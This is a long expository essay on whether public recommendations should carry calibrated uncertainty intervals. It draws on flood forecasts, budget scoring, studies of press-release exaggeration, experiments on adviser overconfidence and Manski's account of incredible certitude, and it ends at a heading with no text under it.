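# Should Public Recommendations Based on Scientific Predictions Carry Calibrated Uncertainty Intervals?

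## Predictions, intervals, calibration and recommendations

Weather services, health agencies, central banks and scientific panels tell the public what they expect to happen, and often what to do about it. Much of this advice rests on a point prediction, a single number for the expected outcome, such as a flood height or an inflation rate. A forecaster can instead give a prediction interval, a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability, such as 90%. Statisticians, psychologists, economists and philosophers have argued over how often public advice should include such ranges. Part of the argument is empirical, about whether forecasters can produce trustworthy ranges and how people use them.

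On Saturday 31 October 2026, the Archuleta County Sheriff's Office in Colorado told everyone still on low ground along four rivers to leave that day. Its notice, which the Pagosa Daily Post published as *ARCHULETA COUNTY FLOOD WARNING* (2026), predicted that the San Juan River at Pagosa Springs would crest at 16.9 feet around midnight on Sunday, but gave no range for that height. For comparison, it listed the previous week's crest of 15.5 feet and the record of 17.8 feet.

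A resident could not work out the chance of any outcome from this. The forecast was 0.9 feet below the record, but the chance of a new record depends on how far such forecasts usually miss. The sheriff's number would be 16.9 whether the standard deviation of the misses (a measure of spread, roughly the size of a typical miss) was 0.3 feet or 3 feet. If the misses follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 0.3 feet makes the chance of a new record about 1 in 700. A standard deviation of 3 feet makes it nearly 2 in 5, and there is also about a 1 in 3 chance that the river stays lower than it was the week before.

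As the weekend went on, it also became hard to tell what kind of number people were reading. On Sunday, The Pagosa Springs Sun warned in *Urgent flood warning* (2026) that the river "could crest as high as 19.71 feet", which sounds like an upper limit. Shortly before noon, in a notice the paper published as *Incident management team issues urgent flood update* (2026), the state's incident management team warned of a higher crest than previously forecast and announced that the town would close to incoming traffic at 2 p.m. Hudson (2026) recalled in *Early Morning, November 2, 2026* that the prediction on the federal government's site that day was 21.91 feet. The river crested at 16.81 feet. The next morning, the paper reported in *San Juan River crests at 16.81 feet* (2026) that the crest was about three feet below "worst-case-scenario predictions", and that the National Weather Service had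 predicted about 22 feet, which is about two feet above that worst case.

Saturday's forecast was off by about an inch and Sunday's by five feet. One flood cannot show whether a forecaster's method is good. The five-foot miss also does not make the evacuation order a mistake, since a modest chance of 22 feet of water may be reason enough to leave.

### Ranges for averages and ranges for outcomes

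A prediction interval gives a range for an outcome that has not yet happened or been observed. A confidence interval gives a range for a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the average effect of a drug. Randahl, Hjort and Williams (2026) make the same distinction in *pintervals*, a paper introducing software that builds prediction intervals, and remark that policymakers are often more interested in outcomes than in model parameters. The two intervals can differ enormously even when they come from the same data.

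In a hypothetical study of 100 people, each person's benefit from a treatment is measured as a score. The average benefit is 4 and the standard deviation between people is 10. An average of 100 scores varies much less than a single score, with a standard deviation of 10/√100, or 1. The 95% confidence interval for the average benefit is therefore 4 ± 1.96 × 1, or about 2 to 6.

A prediction for the next person to take the treatment must include the full person-to-person standard deviation of 10, plus the small uncertainty about the average. If the scores follow a bell curve, the 95% prediction interval is 4 ± 1.96 × 10 × √(1 + 1/100), or about −16 to 24. A patient who reads "average benefit 4 (95% interval 2 to 6)" and expects to gain between 2 and 6 points has misread it. Only about one person in six falls in that range, and about one in three falls below zero.

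A bigger study would not help her much. With 10,000 people instead of 100, the confidence interval shrinks to 3.8 to 4.2, but the prediction interval still runs from about −16 to 24, because more data makes the estimate of the average more precise without reducing the variation between people. Which range a reader needs depends on the decision. A health ministry buying the drug for a million patients can reasonably use the confidence interval, since it cares about the average effect, but a patient who wants to know how the drug might affect her needs the prediction interval.

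The "95%" in a confidence interval describes the method used to compute it. If many teams ran the same study and each computed its interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average. The 95% does not mean that the true average has a 95% chance of lying between 2 and 6, though most people would read it that way.

A credible interval can be read that way. It comes from Bayesian statistics, in which the analyst starts with a prior (a probability distribution for what seemed plausible before the study) and updates it with the data. With a prior so vague that it hardly matters, the 95% credible interval for the average benefit is again about 2 to 6. If the analyst initially thought that most treatments do little, and used a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 as the prior, the interval would be about 1.4 to 5. The probability statement therefore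 depends on the prior the analyst chose.

### Calibration, coverage and sharpness

Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Ranges labeled "90%", for example, should contain the true value 90% of the time. In *Communicating Uncertainty*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (2012) explains that events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and 10% events happen 10% of the time. He reports that American rain forecasts, the standard example, pass this test and that foreign-policy experts, on the whole, have failed it.

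The equivalent of calibration for intervals is coverage, the share of a forecaster's intervals that contained the outcome. If someone issues two hundred 90% intervals and 150 of them contain the outcome, the coverage is 75%. This is overprecision, meaning the intervals were narrower than the record supports. Calibration and coverage are properties of a series of forecasts. As Fischhoff points out, a single event can refute only a forecaster who said 0% or 100%. Any probability in between allows for either outcome, so it has to be checked against a record of forecasts. The San Juan's single crest is therefore little evidence of whether its forecast was well calibrated.

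Compiling the record also takes care, because people act on forecasts and can change the outcome. On 9 December 2025, Skagit County (2025), in Washington State, relayed a predicted crest of 40.65 feet for the Skagit River at the town of Concrete. The next day the county raised the figure to 47.62 feet and advised upriver communities to evacuate. It later reported that the river had crested at 41.1 feet. In *Evaluating NWS staffing and operational posture at the end of 2025*, the weather newsletter balancedweather (2025) first treated this as a worrying failure by the forecasters, but its writer retracted the criticism the same day. The Army Corps of Engineers had seen the forecast, taken over two dams and held back enough water to lower the crests by 4 to 5 feet. A tally that only compared predicted and observed crests would count that reduction, which is most of the 6.5-foot gap, as forecast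 error.

Calibration has a second weakness as a standard. It is easy to meet, even for a forecaster who ignores current conditions. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) illustrates this with a hypothetical example. A number μ represents the state of the atmosphere each day and follows a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation 1. The day's outcome follows a bell curve centred on μ, also with standard deviation 1. An ideal forecaster knows μ and gives a 90% interval reaching 1.64 on either side of it. A "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and uses the long-run spread of outcomes, a bell curve centred on zero with variance 2, so his 90% interval is −2.3 to 2.3 every day.

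Both forecasters' ranges contain the outcome 90% of the time, but the second forecaster's range gives people no more information than an almanac would. His range contains the outcome 98% of the time on a quiet day, when μ is 0, but only about 63% of the time on a day when μ is 2. His 90% average combines too much coverage on quiet days with too little when the weather turns bad, which is when people most need the range to hold.

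He lacks sharpness, which is the narrowness of the intervals. *Verifying probabilistic forecasts* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004) calls a method sharp if its intervals are on average shorter than those of a naive forecast. Sharpness is a merit only in a calibrated forecaster. A point prediction is an interval of zero width, so it is as sharp as a forecast can be, but for a quantity like river height it will almost never contain the outcome. Gneiting and colleagues propose making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration.

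### Doubt about the number and doubt about the evidence

All the ranges so far express direct uncertainty, which is doubt about the number itself. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes this from indirect uncertainty, which is doubt about the quality of the evidence behind the number. In a criminal trial, the chance that a stranger's DNA would match the sample expresses direct uncertainty. The possibility that the laboratory contaminated the sample is a source of indirect uncertainty, and jurors usually hear about it through a caveat or a question in cross-examination, without a figure.

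An interval can describe the first kind of doubt correctly and leave out the second. Van der Bles and colleagues cite two estimates of violent deaths in the Iraq war. One survey estimated 601,027, with a 95% confidence interval of 426,369 to 793,663. Another estimated 151,000, with a 95% range of 104,000 to 223,000. The two ranges are about 200,000 deaths apart at their closest. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap that large. More likely, at least one survey had faults, in whom it reached or what they reported, that its interval did not allow for. A reader shown only one of the ranges would have been far too confident in it.

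The same review ranks nine ways of expressing direct uncertainty, from a full probability distribution (first) to an explicit denial that any uncertainty exists (ninth). An interval ranks second, above looser forms such as ranges with no probability attached, words with official definitions (the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "likely" for a chance of at least 66%) and words without them. Not mentioning uncertainty ranks eighth. India's 2014 tiger survey falls in the upper part of the ranking because it gave a range of 1,945 to 2,491 animals, with a mean estimate of 2,226. Britain's Office for National Statistics used the eighth form in October 2017, when it gave no margin of error in its announcement that unemployment had fallen by 52,000 since the spring.

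### What a recommendation adds

A prediction is a claim about what will happen. A recommendation is a prediction plus a valuation, which is a judgement of how good or bad the possible outcomes would be and what is worth giving up to avoid the bad ones. For example, "The river will probably crest near 17 feet" is a prediction. The recommendation "Leave now" also depends on how much worse it would be for a household to drown than to spend a night in a shelter, which a river gauge can't measure.

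Because advice and probabilities come bundled, people try to infer the probabilities from the advice, and they get them wrong. In October 2005, with avian influenza spreading, Fischhoff and his colleagues asked two groups for the probability that the H5N1 virus would begin passing efficiently between humans within three years. Most of the public health experts said around 10%. A group of technology experts, whom Fischhoff describes as about as clever a lay audience as one could find, gave higher figures. His best guess is that they had noticed how worried the health experts were and assumed the probability must be high. In the same survey, the expected death rate among those infected was about 15%, and he thinks that with a death rate like that, even a 10% chance is plenty of reason for concern.

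The mistake can also lead people to misjudge the officials afterwards. No H5N1 pandemic occurred, and Fischhoff notes that anyone who had taken the officials to mean 70% might conclude that they had been alarmist, even if they had meant 10%. By his account, the press coverage never gave the probability, so it didn't help people judge them.

Some words that look purely scientific also contain value judgments. EFSA, the European Union's food safety authority, advises its scientists on what to do when officials demand a verdict of "safe" or "not safe" instead of a probability. It says that "safe" implies some acceptable level of certainty, and that scientists can give the verdict without qualification once somebody has defined that level. Setting the level is a choice about how much risk to tolerate. Some bodies decline to make that choice. The Swinomish Indian Tribal Community and its partners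 published new flood maps for the Skagit valley after an evacuation order covering 75,000 people. In *Understanding Current and Future Skagit Flood Risk Through New Modeling Capabilities* (2026), they state that their purpose is "to provide information, not recommendations".

### The argument for publishing intervals

With these terms in hand, the case for calibrated intervals in public advice comes to five premises and a conclusion.

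1. Public bodies commonly state predictions with more certainty than their evidence supports.
2. Scientists can supply calibrated intervals.
3. People decide better with those intervals than with the single number.
4. Non-specialists can understand them.
5. Stating the intervals does not cost so much trust, or so much useful action, that silence would be better.

Therefore, calibrated intervals should accompany public recommendations.

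The first premise is a complaint about a habit that the economist Charles Manski calls "incredible certitude", a term that appears in the National Academy of Sciences' *The Science of Science Communication III* (2018). A number given without an interval is not always an example of this habit, since the forecaster and the audience may both know that the number is rough. The premise therefore depends on cases in which the audience or the forecaster does not know this.

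The second and third premises are in tension. The second is easy to satisfy alone, as the climatological forecaster does every day, but his intervals would rarely change what anyone does, so they do little for the third. The argument works only if scientists can supply ranges that are calibrated and also sharp enough to matter to somebody's choice. How sharp they must be depends on the choice. Randahl and colleagues note that in forecasting armed conflict, people who have to decide where to send resources may care less about the expected number of deaths than about the chance that deaths pass some threshold. A wide interval is enough for such an aid agency if it lies wholly on one side of the threshold, while a narrow interval that straddles the threshold may not help the agency decide.

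The fourth premise mainly supports the third, and it should not be taken for granted. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that even researchers often misinterpret confidence intervals, and that there is too little research on how to convey uncertainty to laypeople. Still, people can use a range without being able to define it. A farmer who hears a forecast of "between 2 and 30 millimetres" of rain can understand it well enough to decide to cover the hay.

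The fifth premise is a comparison, and people who argue about it tend to forget one side. An objection must show that admitting uncertainty loses more trust than omitting it does. The losses from omission include the trust lost when a confident number turns out wrong. Van der Bles and colleagues describe a tacit belief among scientists and officials that admitting uncertainty signals incompetence and helps critics. They contrast this with the philosopher Onora O'Neill's view that openness may build trust, and they found the research on the question rather limited.

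The premises are factual, but the conclusion is about what public bodies ought to do, so the argument also needs a value judgment, roughly that these bodies ought to give people what helps them decide, unless doing so causes more harm than it prevents. Most parties to the dispute would grant that. The conclusion can also be defended in a way that depends much less on consequences. Fischhoff writes that experts *owe* decision-makers a candid account of what they do and do not know, and someone who takes that seriously as a duty could hold to it even if candour reduced trust slightly. The duty still presupposes the second premise, because experts cannot be obliged to provide calibrated intervals that nobody can produce.

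The conclusion can mean at least three things, and they depend on the premises to quite different degrees. If recommendations should always carry an interval, all the premises must hold in every case, and one emergency in which the range would confuse and delay people refutes the conclusion. If they should carry one by default, the premises must usually hold, and anyone who leaves the interval out has to explain why. If they should provide one on request, the conclusion needs little more than the second premise, because the people who receive the interval have looked for it. In Pagosa Springs, the "on request" reading would have meant a web page, separate from the evacuation order, giving the range around the 16.9 feet. The "by default" reading would have put the range in the order itself unless the sheriff had a reason to leave it out. The "always" reading would have required the range even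 in a text message telling people to run.

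## Why predictions are published without intervals

The argument's first premise is that public bodies overstate their certainty. Critics who say this can have several faults in mind, and an interval corrects only some of them.

Suppose researchers follow several thousand people for ten years and find that those who walked every day developed dementia 20% less often, with a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 34%. The university's press office might announce only the 20% and omit the interval. If it instead reports that walking cuts the risk by 4% to 34%, that interval is too narrow, because it allows only for chance in who joined the study and not for the possibility that people in the early stages of dementia walk less. The headline "Walking prevents dementia" would overstate the result, since the researchers only observed walkers and did not assign anyone to walk. "Walk every day to protect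 your memory" turns a weak finding into advice, though the advice may still be good because walking is cheap and healthy.

Adding the range would fix the announcement that gave only the 20% figure, but it wouldn't correct the headline's causal claim and might even make that claim look more scientific. So although there is a good deal of evidence that press releases exaggerate, it is not necessarily evidence about missing intervals.

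### Manski's six kinds of certitude

Manski (2011) points out in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* that conclusions come from data plus assumptions. With the data fixed, an analyst can reach a stronger conclusion only by assuming more, and the more he assumes, the less credible the conclusion becomes. Manski calls this the law of decreasing credibility. An analyst who is willing to assume enough can therefore always produce an exact prediction. Manski also describes six practices that lead analysts and reporters to excessive certainty.

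A conventional certitude is a prediction that is generally accepted as true but may not be. Manski's main example comes from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates for Congress what bills would cost. In March 2010, CBO told the Speaker of the House that President Obama's health care legislation would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The 25-page letter gave no measure of uncertainty for this figure, and The New York Times reported it without question. For the following decade, CBO gave only a "broad range" of savings, between a quarter and a half of one percent of GDP. Manski sees no good reason to treat the forecast as certain for the first ten years and uncertain only afterward, since doctors and patients could change their behaviour soon after the law passed.

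Duelling certitudes are contradictory predictions that each side states as exact. Three days after CBO's letter, its former director Douglas Holtz-Eakin wrote that the same legislation would raise deficits by $562 billion. The two figures were $700 billion apart, and neither came with a range. Two studies of cocaine policy conflicted similarly in the 1990s. Analysts at the RAND Corporation estimated that cutting American consumption by 1% would take $783 million of extra spending on drug control in the source countries, but only $34 million on treatment. Analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses estimated that interdiction near the source could achieve the same cut for a few tens of millions a year. The White House's drug policy director cited the RAND study in Congress to argue for treatment, and a subcommittee chairman cited the Institute's study to argue for interdiction. Manski chaired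 a National Research Council committee that examined both studies and found neither a persuasive basis for policy.

Conflating science and advocacy means choosing assumptions to reach a conclusion one already holds. Manski says the economist Milton Friedman did this in a 1955 case for school vouchers. Friedman cited no evidence on how school finance affects learning. He answered arguments for public schools, such as the claim that they give children shared values, by saying it was not clear the arguments held. This put the burden of proof on defenders of the existing system, who could in the same way put it on advocates of vouchers. The example is Manski's least convincing, since Friedman stated his values at the outset and made no numerical prediction.

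An analyst engages in wishful extrapolation when they apply a result to a new setting using assumptions that nobody has good reason to believe. The US Food and Drug Administration approves drugs based on randomised trials, and even the longest usually run for only two or three years. The participants are volunteers, who may respond differently from other patients, and a trial of a heart drug may measure cholesterol instead of heart attacks. The agency requires trials large enough to limit statistical uncertainty, so a confidence interval is usually available. But the interval for such a heart drug describes its effect on volunteers' cholesterol, while patients want to know whether it will prevent heart attacks.

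Illogical certitude is a conclusion that does not follow. For example, some writers have argued that social policy can do little about IQ because it is highly heritable, meaning that a large share of its variation across a population is associated with genetic differences. The economist Arthur Goldberger replied in 1979 that, by the same reasoning, if most variation in eyesight were genetic, a commission on handing out eyeglasses "might as well pack up".

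Manski calls premature or exaggerated reporting "media overreach." In July 2010 The New York Times reported on its front page that an outstanding kindergarten teacher is worth about $320,000 a year, counting what the pupils would later earn. The figure came from conference slides. The economists had not yet released a paper, so readers could not examine the assumptions behind it.

These cases show that respected people and institutions do such things, but not how often, because Manski chose them as illustrations, not as a sample. Ranges would also help in some of these cases far more than in others. If CBO and Holtz-Eakin had each shown how their estimates depended on their assumptions, Congress could have seen what they disagreed about. A range would not have justified drawing policy conclusions from heritability.

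### The score of the American Health Care Act

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) gives single numbers as a matter of policy, so its estimates are better evidence that predictions are published without intervals than a few chosen cases would be. The law requires CBO to estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee of Congress approves, and CBO (2025) explains in a primer that it produces a specific amount "rather than a range".

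In March 2017, House Republicans were trying to repeal parts of the Affordable Care Act with a bill called the American Health Care Act. On 13 March, the Congressional Budget Office and the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that the bill would reduce deficits by $337 billion over the decade to 2026, and that 24 million more people would be uninsured in 2026 than under existing law.

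The $337 billion saving was a fairly small difference between two large numbers. The agencies expected the bill to cut spending by $1.2 trillion and revenue by $0.9 trillion. If the spending cuts were 10% smaller than expected and the revenue estimate was right, the saving would shrink by $120 billion, or more than a third. If the revenue loss was also 10% smaller, most of the error would cancel and the saving would still be about $300 billion. The uncertainty in the saving therefore depends on whether the two errors are correlated, which readers could not work out from the published figures.

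Both parts depended on other people's choices. The agencies had to predict how many states would drop or decline an expansion of Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and how many people would stop buying insurance once the government no longer fined them for going without it.

They acknowledged the difficulty in two sentences, which said that the responses of states, insurers, employers, doctors and others were "all difficult to predict" and that they had tried to produce estimates "in the middle of the distribution of potential outcomes". When the House prepared amendments, CBO estimated that the new version would save $186 billion less, and repeated the two sentences word for word. The drop came from changes to the bill, so it isn't evidence of an error in the first estimate. But because the wording was identical, legislators could not tell from it whether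 one version was harder to predict than the other.

If the agencies had a distribution in mind, they could have published some of it. Manski (2018), in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, suggests reporting its 0.10 and 0.90 quantiles, the values that the outcome has a 10% and a 90% chance of falling below. If the agencies were calibrated, about eight outcomes in ten would fall between them. The published estimate is compatible with very different ranges. To use invented numbers, a range of savings from $150 billion to $500 billion would have shown Congress that the bill would very probably save money, while a range from a $100 billion loss to a $750 billion saving would have left some doubt about whether it would save money.

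Such ranges would be hard to check. CBO describes its cost estimates as the difference between two uncertain things, deficits with a law and deficits without it. The Senate never passed the bill, so nobody will find out what it would have saved. Even when Congress enacts a law, nobody observes what deficits would have been without it.

Douglas Elmendorf, who directed CBO when it scored Obama's law, explained in a set of slides, *Communicating Uncertainty in Budgetary and Economic Estimates* (2014), that the agency publishes single values because the budget process requires them. For example, the 2017 bill was subject to a test of whether it would add more than $5 billion to deficits in any of the four decades after 2026. A range from a $20 billion saving to a $20 billion cost would not settle that question unless the rules said which point in the range counts.

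This explains why there must be a single number, but not why it must be published without a range. Manski reads the 1974 act that created CBO as allowing ranges. He argues that the agency could publish a low and a high score and use some convention to mark the official point between them. However, CBO cannot change the scoring guidelines without the agreement of the congressional budget committees and the White House budget office.

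Elmendorf's second reason was that most of CBO's models do not readily produce ranges, and that building ranges takes time. He had a point, but CBO has produced them for other work. *The Uncertainty of Budget Projections* describes the 90% ranges CBO built in 2006 for its general budget projections. In 2014 the agency estimated that a minimum wage of $10.10 would cost 500,000 jobs, with a likely range from almost none to a million. CBO (2026) published the code of a model that estimates the uncertainty of its forecasts of unemployment, inflation and a Treasury interest rate. For bills, it still promises only a section discussing particular areas of uncertainty. Ranges are probably easier to build for budget projections, because CBO makes those every year and can measure its past errors, whereas it has no such record for a new health care bill.

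Elmendorf also complained that people "tend to cite the part of a range they prefer". In the minimum wage debate, for example, opponents could quote a million lost jobs and supporters almost none. He offered no evidence on how common this is. Legislators can similarly pick the point estimate they prefer when estimates conflict, as they did with cocaine.

The budget rules are the most clearly documented explanation for missing intervals, but they apply in only one setting and cannot explain why a university or a newspaper leaves out a range.

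### What press offices gain by exaggerating

Manski's more general explanation is what he calls the "lure" of incredible certitude. Scientists reward strong and novel findings, and the public rewards simple analyses with clear recommendations, so researchers are tempted to assume more than they can defend. His evidence is mostly anecdotes. At a conference in 1988, the econometrician Jerry Hausman told him, "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point." Manski also repeats a story, which he says may be apocryphal, that President Lyndon Johnson answered an economist's range with "Ranges are for cattle". He concedes that economists had often suggested this explanation without analysing it. Other researchers have tested parts of it.

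Universities want their research in the news, and a press officer may expect a bolder release to get more coverage. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 releases from 20 leading British universities with the journal articles behind them and with 668 news stories. The study graded the advice in each text, from none, through hints and recommendations to professionals, to direct instructions to the reader. In the 213 cases where the article, the release or the news contained any advice, 40% of releases gave more explicit advice than the article, which the study counted as exaggeration. A third of the releases about correlational studies also made stronger causal claims than the article did.

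When a press release had exaggerated the advice, 58% of the news stories about it did so too, compared with 17% when it had not. This is an association, and the researchers could not observe how journalists wrote the stories, but it weakens the common complaint that the media invent the exaggeration.

Press releases that exaggerated their advice were only slightly more likely to get into the news (59%, compared with 52% of the rest), and chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

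Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the exercise on 348 releases from 2014 and 2015. The result for causal claims held up well, with 82% of stories overstating the cause when the release did and 16% when it did not. For advice they found no such link, and stories were if anything slightly less likely to exaggerate when the release did. They suspect that their measure of exaggerated advice may be flawed. If a study links chocolate to a lower risk of disease, a press officer may sensibly add that people should not eat too much of it, and the researchers would have coded this as exaggerated advice. The 40% is therefore a doubtful estimate of how often universities give bad advice.

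The two studies made six comparisons of news coverage between exaggerated and other releases, looking at advice, causal claims and claims about humans drawn from animal research. Exaggerated releases got more coverage in all six, by 1 to 12 percentage points. None of the differences was statistically significant, and some releases appear in more than one comparison, so this is weak evidence. But Bratton and colleagues also cite a Dutch study in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news, so exaggeration may sometimes increase coverage.

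The reverse fear is that cautious wording reduces news coverage. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) tested this in a randomised trial with nine British press offices, which sent the researchers 312 releases before issuing them. The researchers randomly assigned each release to receive one of four suggestions: wording that matched the strength of the evidence, an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect, both, or a trivial change such as "drink" for "beverage". The offices could refuse the suggestions. Journalists picked up 53% of the releases for which the researchers had suggested a statement about cause and effect, and 56% of the others.

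The trial was a weaker test than it sounds, because press officers turned down many of the suggestions and often added such statements to releases where none had been suggested. As a result, 40% of the releases in the intervention groups carried a statement, against 17% in the other groups. With so small a difference, the trial could have missed a real drop in news coverage. The result is more encouraging when releases are compared by what they contained, with 66% of those carrying a statement making the news and 52% of those without. But press officers had partly chosen which releases would carry one, so the statements may not explain the difference.

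The studies thoroughly document that press releases overstate findings, at least about causes. The hope of coverage is a plausible motive, and press officers could act on it even if overstatement did not bring more coverage. But the trial by Adams and colleagues used statements about cause and effect, and did not test whether journalists lose interest when they see an interval such as "4% to 34%".

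### Advisers and forecasters in competition

Consultants, think tanks and television experts compete for attention, and a customer who cannot judge their knowledge may go by how sure they sound. Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, set up experimental markets in which advisers tried to sell their advice. The advisers were overconfident both in an experiment where several of them competed and in one where each dealt with a single customer. Overconfidence helped them sell, and competition increased it.

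*Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, a press report on Moore's research copied on the blog Crossing Wall Street, shows the mechanism more clearly. Customers had to guess weights and could buy advice. Before buying, they could see how confident each adviser was but not which weights the adviser had chosen. The more confident advisers found more buyers, and advisers gave increasingly precise answers over the rounds. Customers did begin to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this. When customers could only take or leave one person's advice, the answers stopped becoming more precise.

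This is direct evidence that competition can cause overprecision, but how much it causes outside the laboratory depends on whether customers check advisers' accuracy. *Cheap Talk and Credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) found that people gave confident advisers low credibility ratings after learning that the advisers had been inaccurate. When information about accuracy was missing or cost money, confident advisers kept their influence whether they were right or not. People were also less interested in buying a confident adviser's record, even though those records are the most useful to have.

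On this account, false precision should last longest where the outcome is known late or never. People can check a rain forecast the next day, but a ten-year budget score has usually left the news long before anyone can test it. This fits Fischhoff's observation that American rain forecasts are calibrated while the judgements of foreign-policy experts mostly are not, although rain forecasters and foreign-policy experts differ in many other ways.

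Gaertig and Simmons (2018) raised a different objection in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, where they suspected that earlier experiments had mixed up an adviser's manner with the content of the advice. In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, people thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a range, stated a probability, or said that one outcome was more likely than another. When participants had to choose between two advisers, more of them chose the one who gave uncertain advice than the one who gave certain advice.

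The results are compatible with Radzevick and Moore's. Customers may reward a confident manner, or a high confidence score when that is all they see, without wanting anyone to hide a range. An official can sound confident while giving a range, for example by saying "we expect 15 to 18 feet, and our ranges have been right nine times in ten." If advisers omit ranges because they think the public dislikes them, the penalty they fear may be smaller than they believe, or may not exist.

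Economic forecasters can also gain from being right when others are wrong. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, modelled firms that pay their forecasters partly for accuracy and partly for the publicity of a correct call. In a simplified version of the publicity incentive, ten forecasters all believe there is a 60% chance that growth will be 3% and a 40% chance that it will be 1%, and those who name the right figure share a prize. If all ten say 3%, each can expect 6% of the prize (0.6 ÷ 10). The first to switch to 1% can expect 40%. Forecasters keep switching until six say 3% and four say 1%, when each expects 10% of the prize (0.6 ÷ 6, or 0.4 ÷ 4) and nobody gains by switching.

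The public now hears two contradictory predictions from ten people who agree completely, and none of them has reported the useful information, the 60% and the 40%. Laster and colleagues found this kind of behaviour in twenty years of forecasts from the Blue Chip survey of American economists. The average forecast was more accurate than almost every individual forecaster's, yet many forecasters regularly departed from it by a substantial amount. How far they departed varied with their industry, as the model predicts.

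Concern for reputation can also pull forecasts together. *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) compares two theories. Suppose that everyone expects growth of 2%, that a forecaster's private information points to 4%, and that the two are equally reliable, so her honest forecast is 3%. In a winner-take-all contest, she should announce more than 3%, where she has fewer rivals. If she instead wants clients to think she is well informed, and they take her forecasts at face value, she should announce less than 3%, because unusual private information is more often wrong and she does not want clients to think hers is. Once clients correct for this, she can no longer credibly convey an exact figure, and her forecast becomes vaguer.

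Both papers are about which number a forecaster announces, so they explain missing intervals only indirectly. A prize for the right number gives nobody a reason to publish a range, and the reputational theory actually predicts less precision. The Blue Chip data support the idea that forecasters adjust their numbers to get publicity. It is a reasonable guess that they leave out ranges for the same reason.

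### Officials who want one number

Doubts that experts have stated can still be left out of what the public is told. On 24 September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which set out a case for war. It drew on assessments by the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers. After the invasion, inspectors found no active weapons programmes. According to van der Bles and colleagues, the official inquiry, the Butler Review, concluded in 2004 that the committee's secret assessments had expressed uncertainty that the dossier omitted or did not make clear enough. The review called this "a serious weakness" but found no deliberate distortion.

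The inquiry did find that the government wanted a document it could use to argue for its policy, while the committee wanted to give a dispassionate assessment. The government therefore had a motive to leave out caveats, and caveats were lost, which makes the incentive a credible explanation. However, the finding about distortion makes it less likely that officials simply deleted what did not suit them. In the United States the failure came earlier. A Senate committee concluded that the intelligence agencies had not adequately explained the uncertainties even to policymakers.

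The doubts about the dossier concerned the quality of the intelligence, which is indirect uncertainty. The public needed a plain statement that some of the sources were weak, rather than a prediction interval.

Agencies may also have a financial motive for leaving out intervals. Manski quotes the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who wrote in 1963 that statistical offices defend their figures "even to an unreasonable degree" because Congress had more than once threatened their funding when it suspected the figures were not fully accurate. Morgenstern was in a position to know, but his account is testimony rather than measured evidence.

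Some experts expect so little of politicians that they hardly ask for ranges. *Perspectives on econometric modelling to inform policy* reports interviews about a British proposal for a minimum price on alcohol. It quotes an academic who thought that supporters were too certain of the model's results, but who did not expect ministers to say "40 fewer deaths plus or minus 35". Taken at face value, that range of 5 to 75 fewer deaths would still have supported the claim that the policy saves lives, so a minister in favour of the policy had less to fear from the range than the academic supposed.

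British practice suggests that officials' demand for a single number is not inevitable. Manski notes that government agencies proposing legislation to Parliament had to give a central estimate of its costs and benefits, with upper and lower bounds. It would be odd for a government to require ranges if politicians were unable to use them. Manski has no clear idea why the norms in London and Washington differ.

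### Habit, missing methods and fear of confusing people

People also omit uncertainty when they have little to gain by showing it. In *Why Authors Don't Visualize Uncertainty*, Hullman (2020) surveyed 90 people who regularly make charts for others as part of their work, and interviewed 13 influential designers. They largely agreed that showing uncertainty is valuable, but leaving it out was the norm. Their reasons included not wanting to confuse or overwhelm readers, not having the information, and not knowing how to calculate it. Some did not want their data to look questionable, which is closer to an incentive to leave uncertainty out.

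The survey is good evidence of the reasons authors give, but it cannot show whether readers would be confused, and people may prefer to cite their readers' limits before their own. Laura Helmuth, then an editor at The Washington Post, described a similar pressure on journalists in the National Academy of Sciences' chapter *Communicating Uncertainty*. She explained that reporters already have so much to explain that uncertainty "is a battle that we often put off".

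Lack of method matters most where uncertainty comes from a model's assumptions rather than from a small sample. Standard software can compute a confidence interval, but it does not measure how far an analyst should trust the model. Manski observed in *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* that researchers acknowledged they were unsure how the disease spread and how people would respond to policy, but had not measured these uncertainties well. Analysts can go on writing "these estimates are uncertain" for years because it satisfies the duty to mention doubt without requiring anyone to work out how much there is.

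Some of the habit may come from scientific training. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) partly blames the popularity of Occam's razor, the maxim that the simplest of several competing explanations is the best. Suppose two models fit the past equally well, but the simpler one predicts a 2% rise in unemployment and the other predicts 6%. A scientist who follows the maxim reports only the 2%, although nothing in the data counted against the 6%. Friedman advised economists to choose between equally successful hypotheses by simplicity and "fruitfulness", and admitted that the choice was to some extent arbitrary. Such teaching plausibly encourages single answers, but Manski bases his argument on texts and does not measure the effect on what scientists publish.

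### The pull towards understatement

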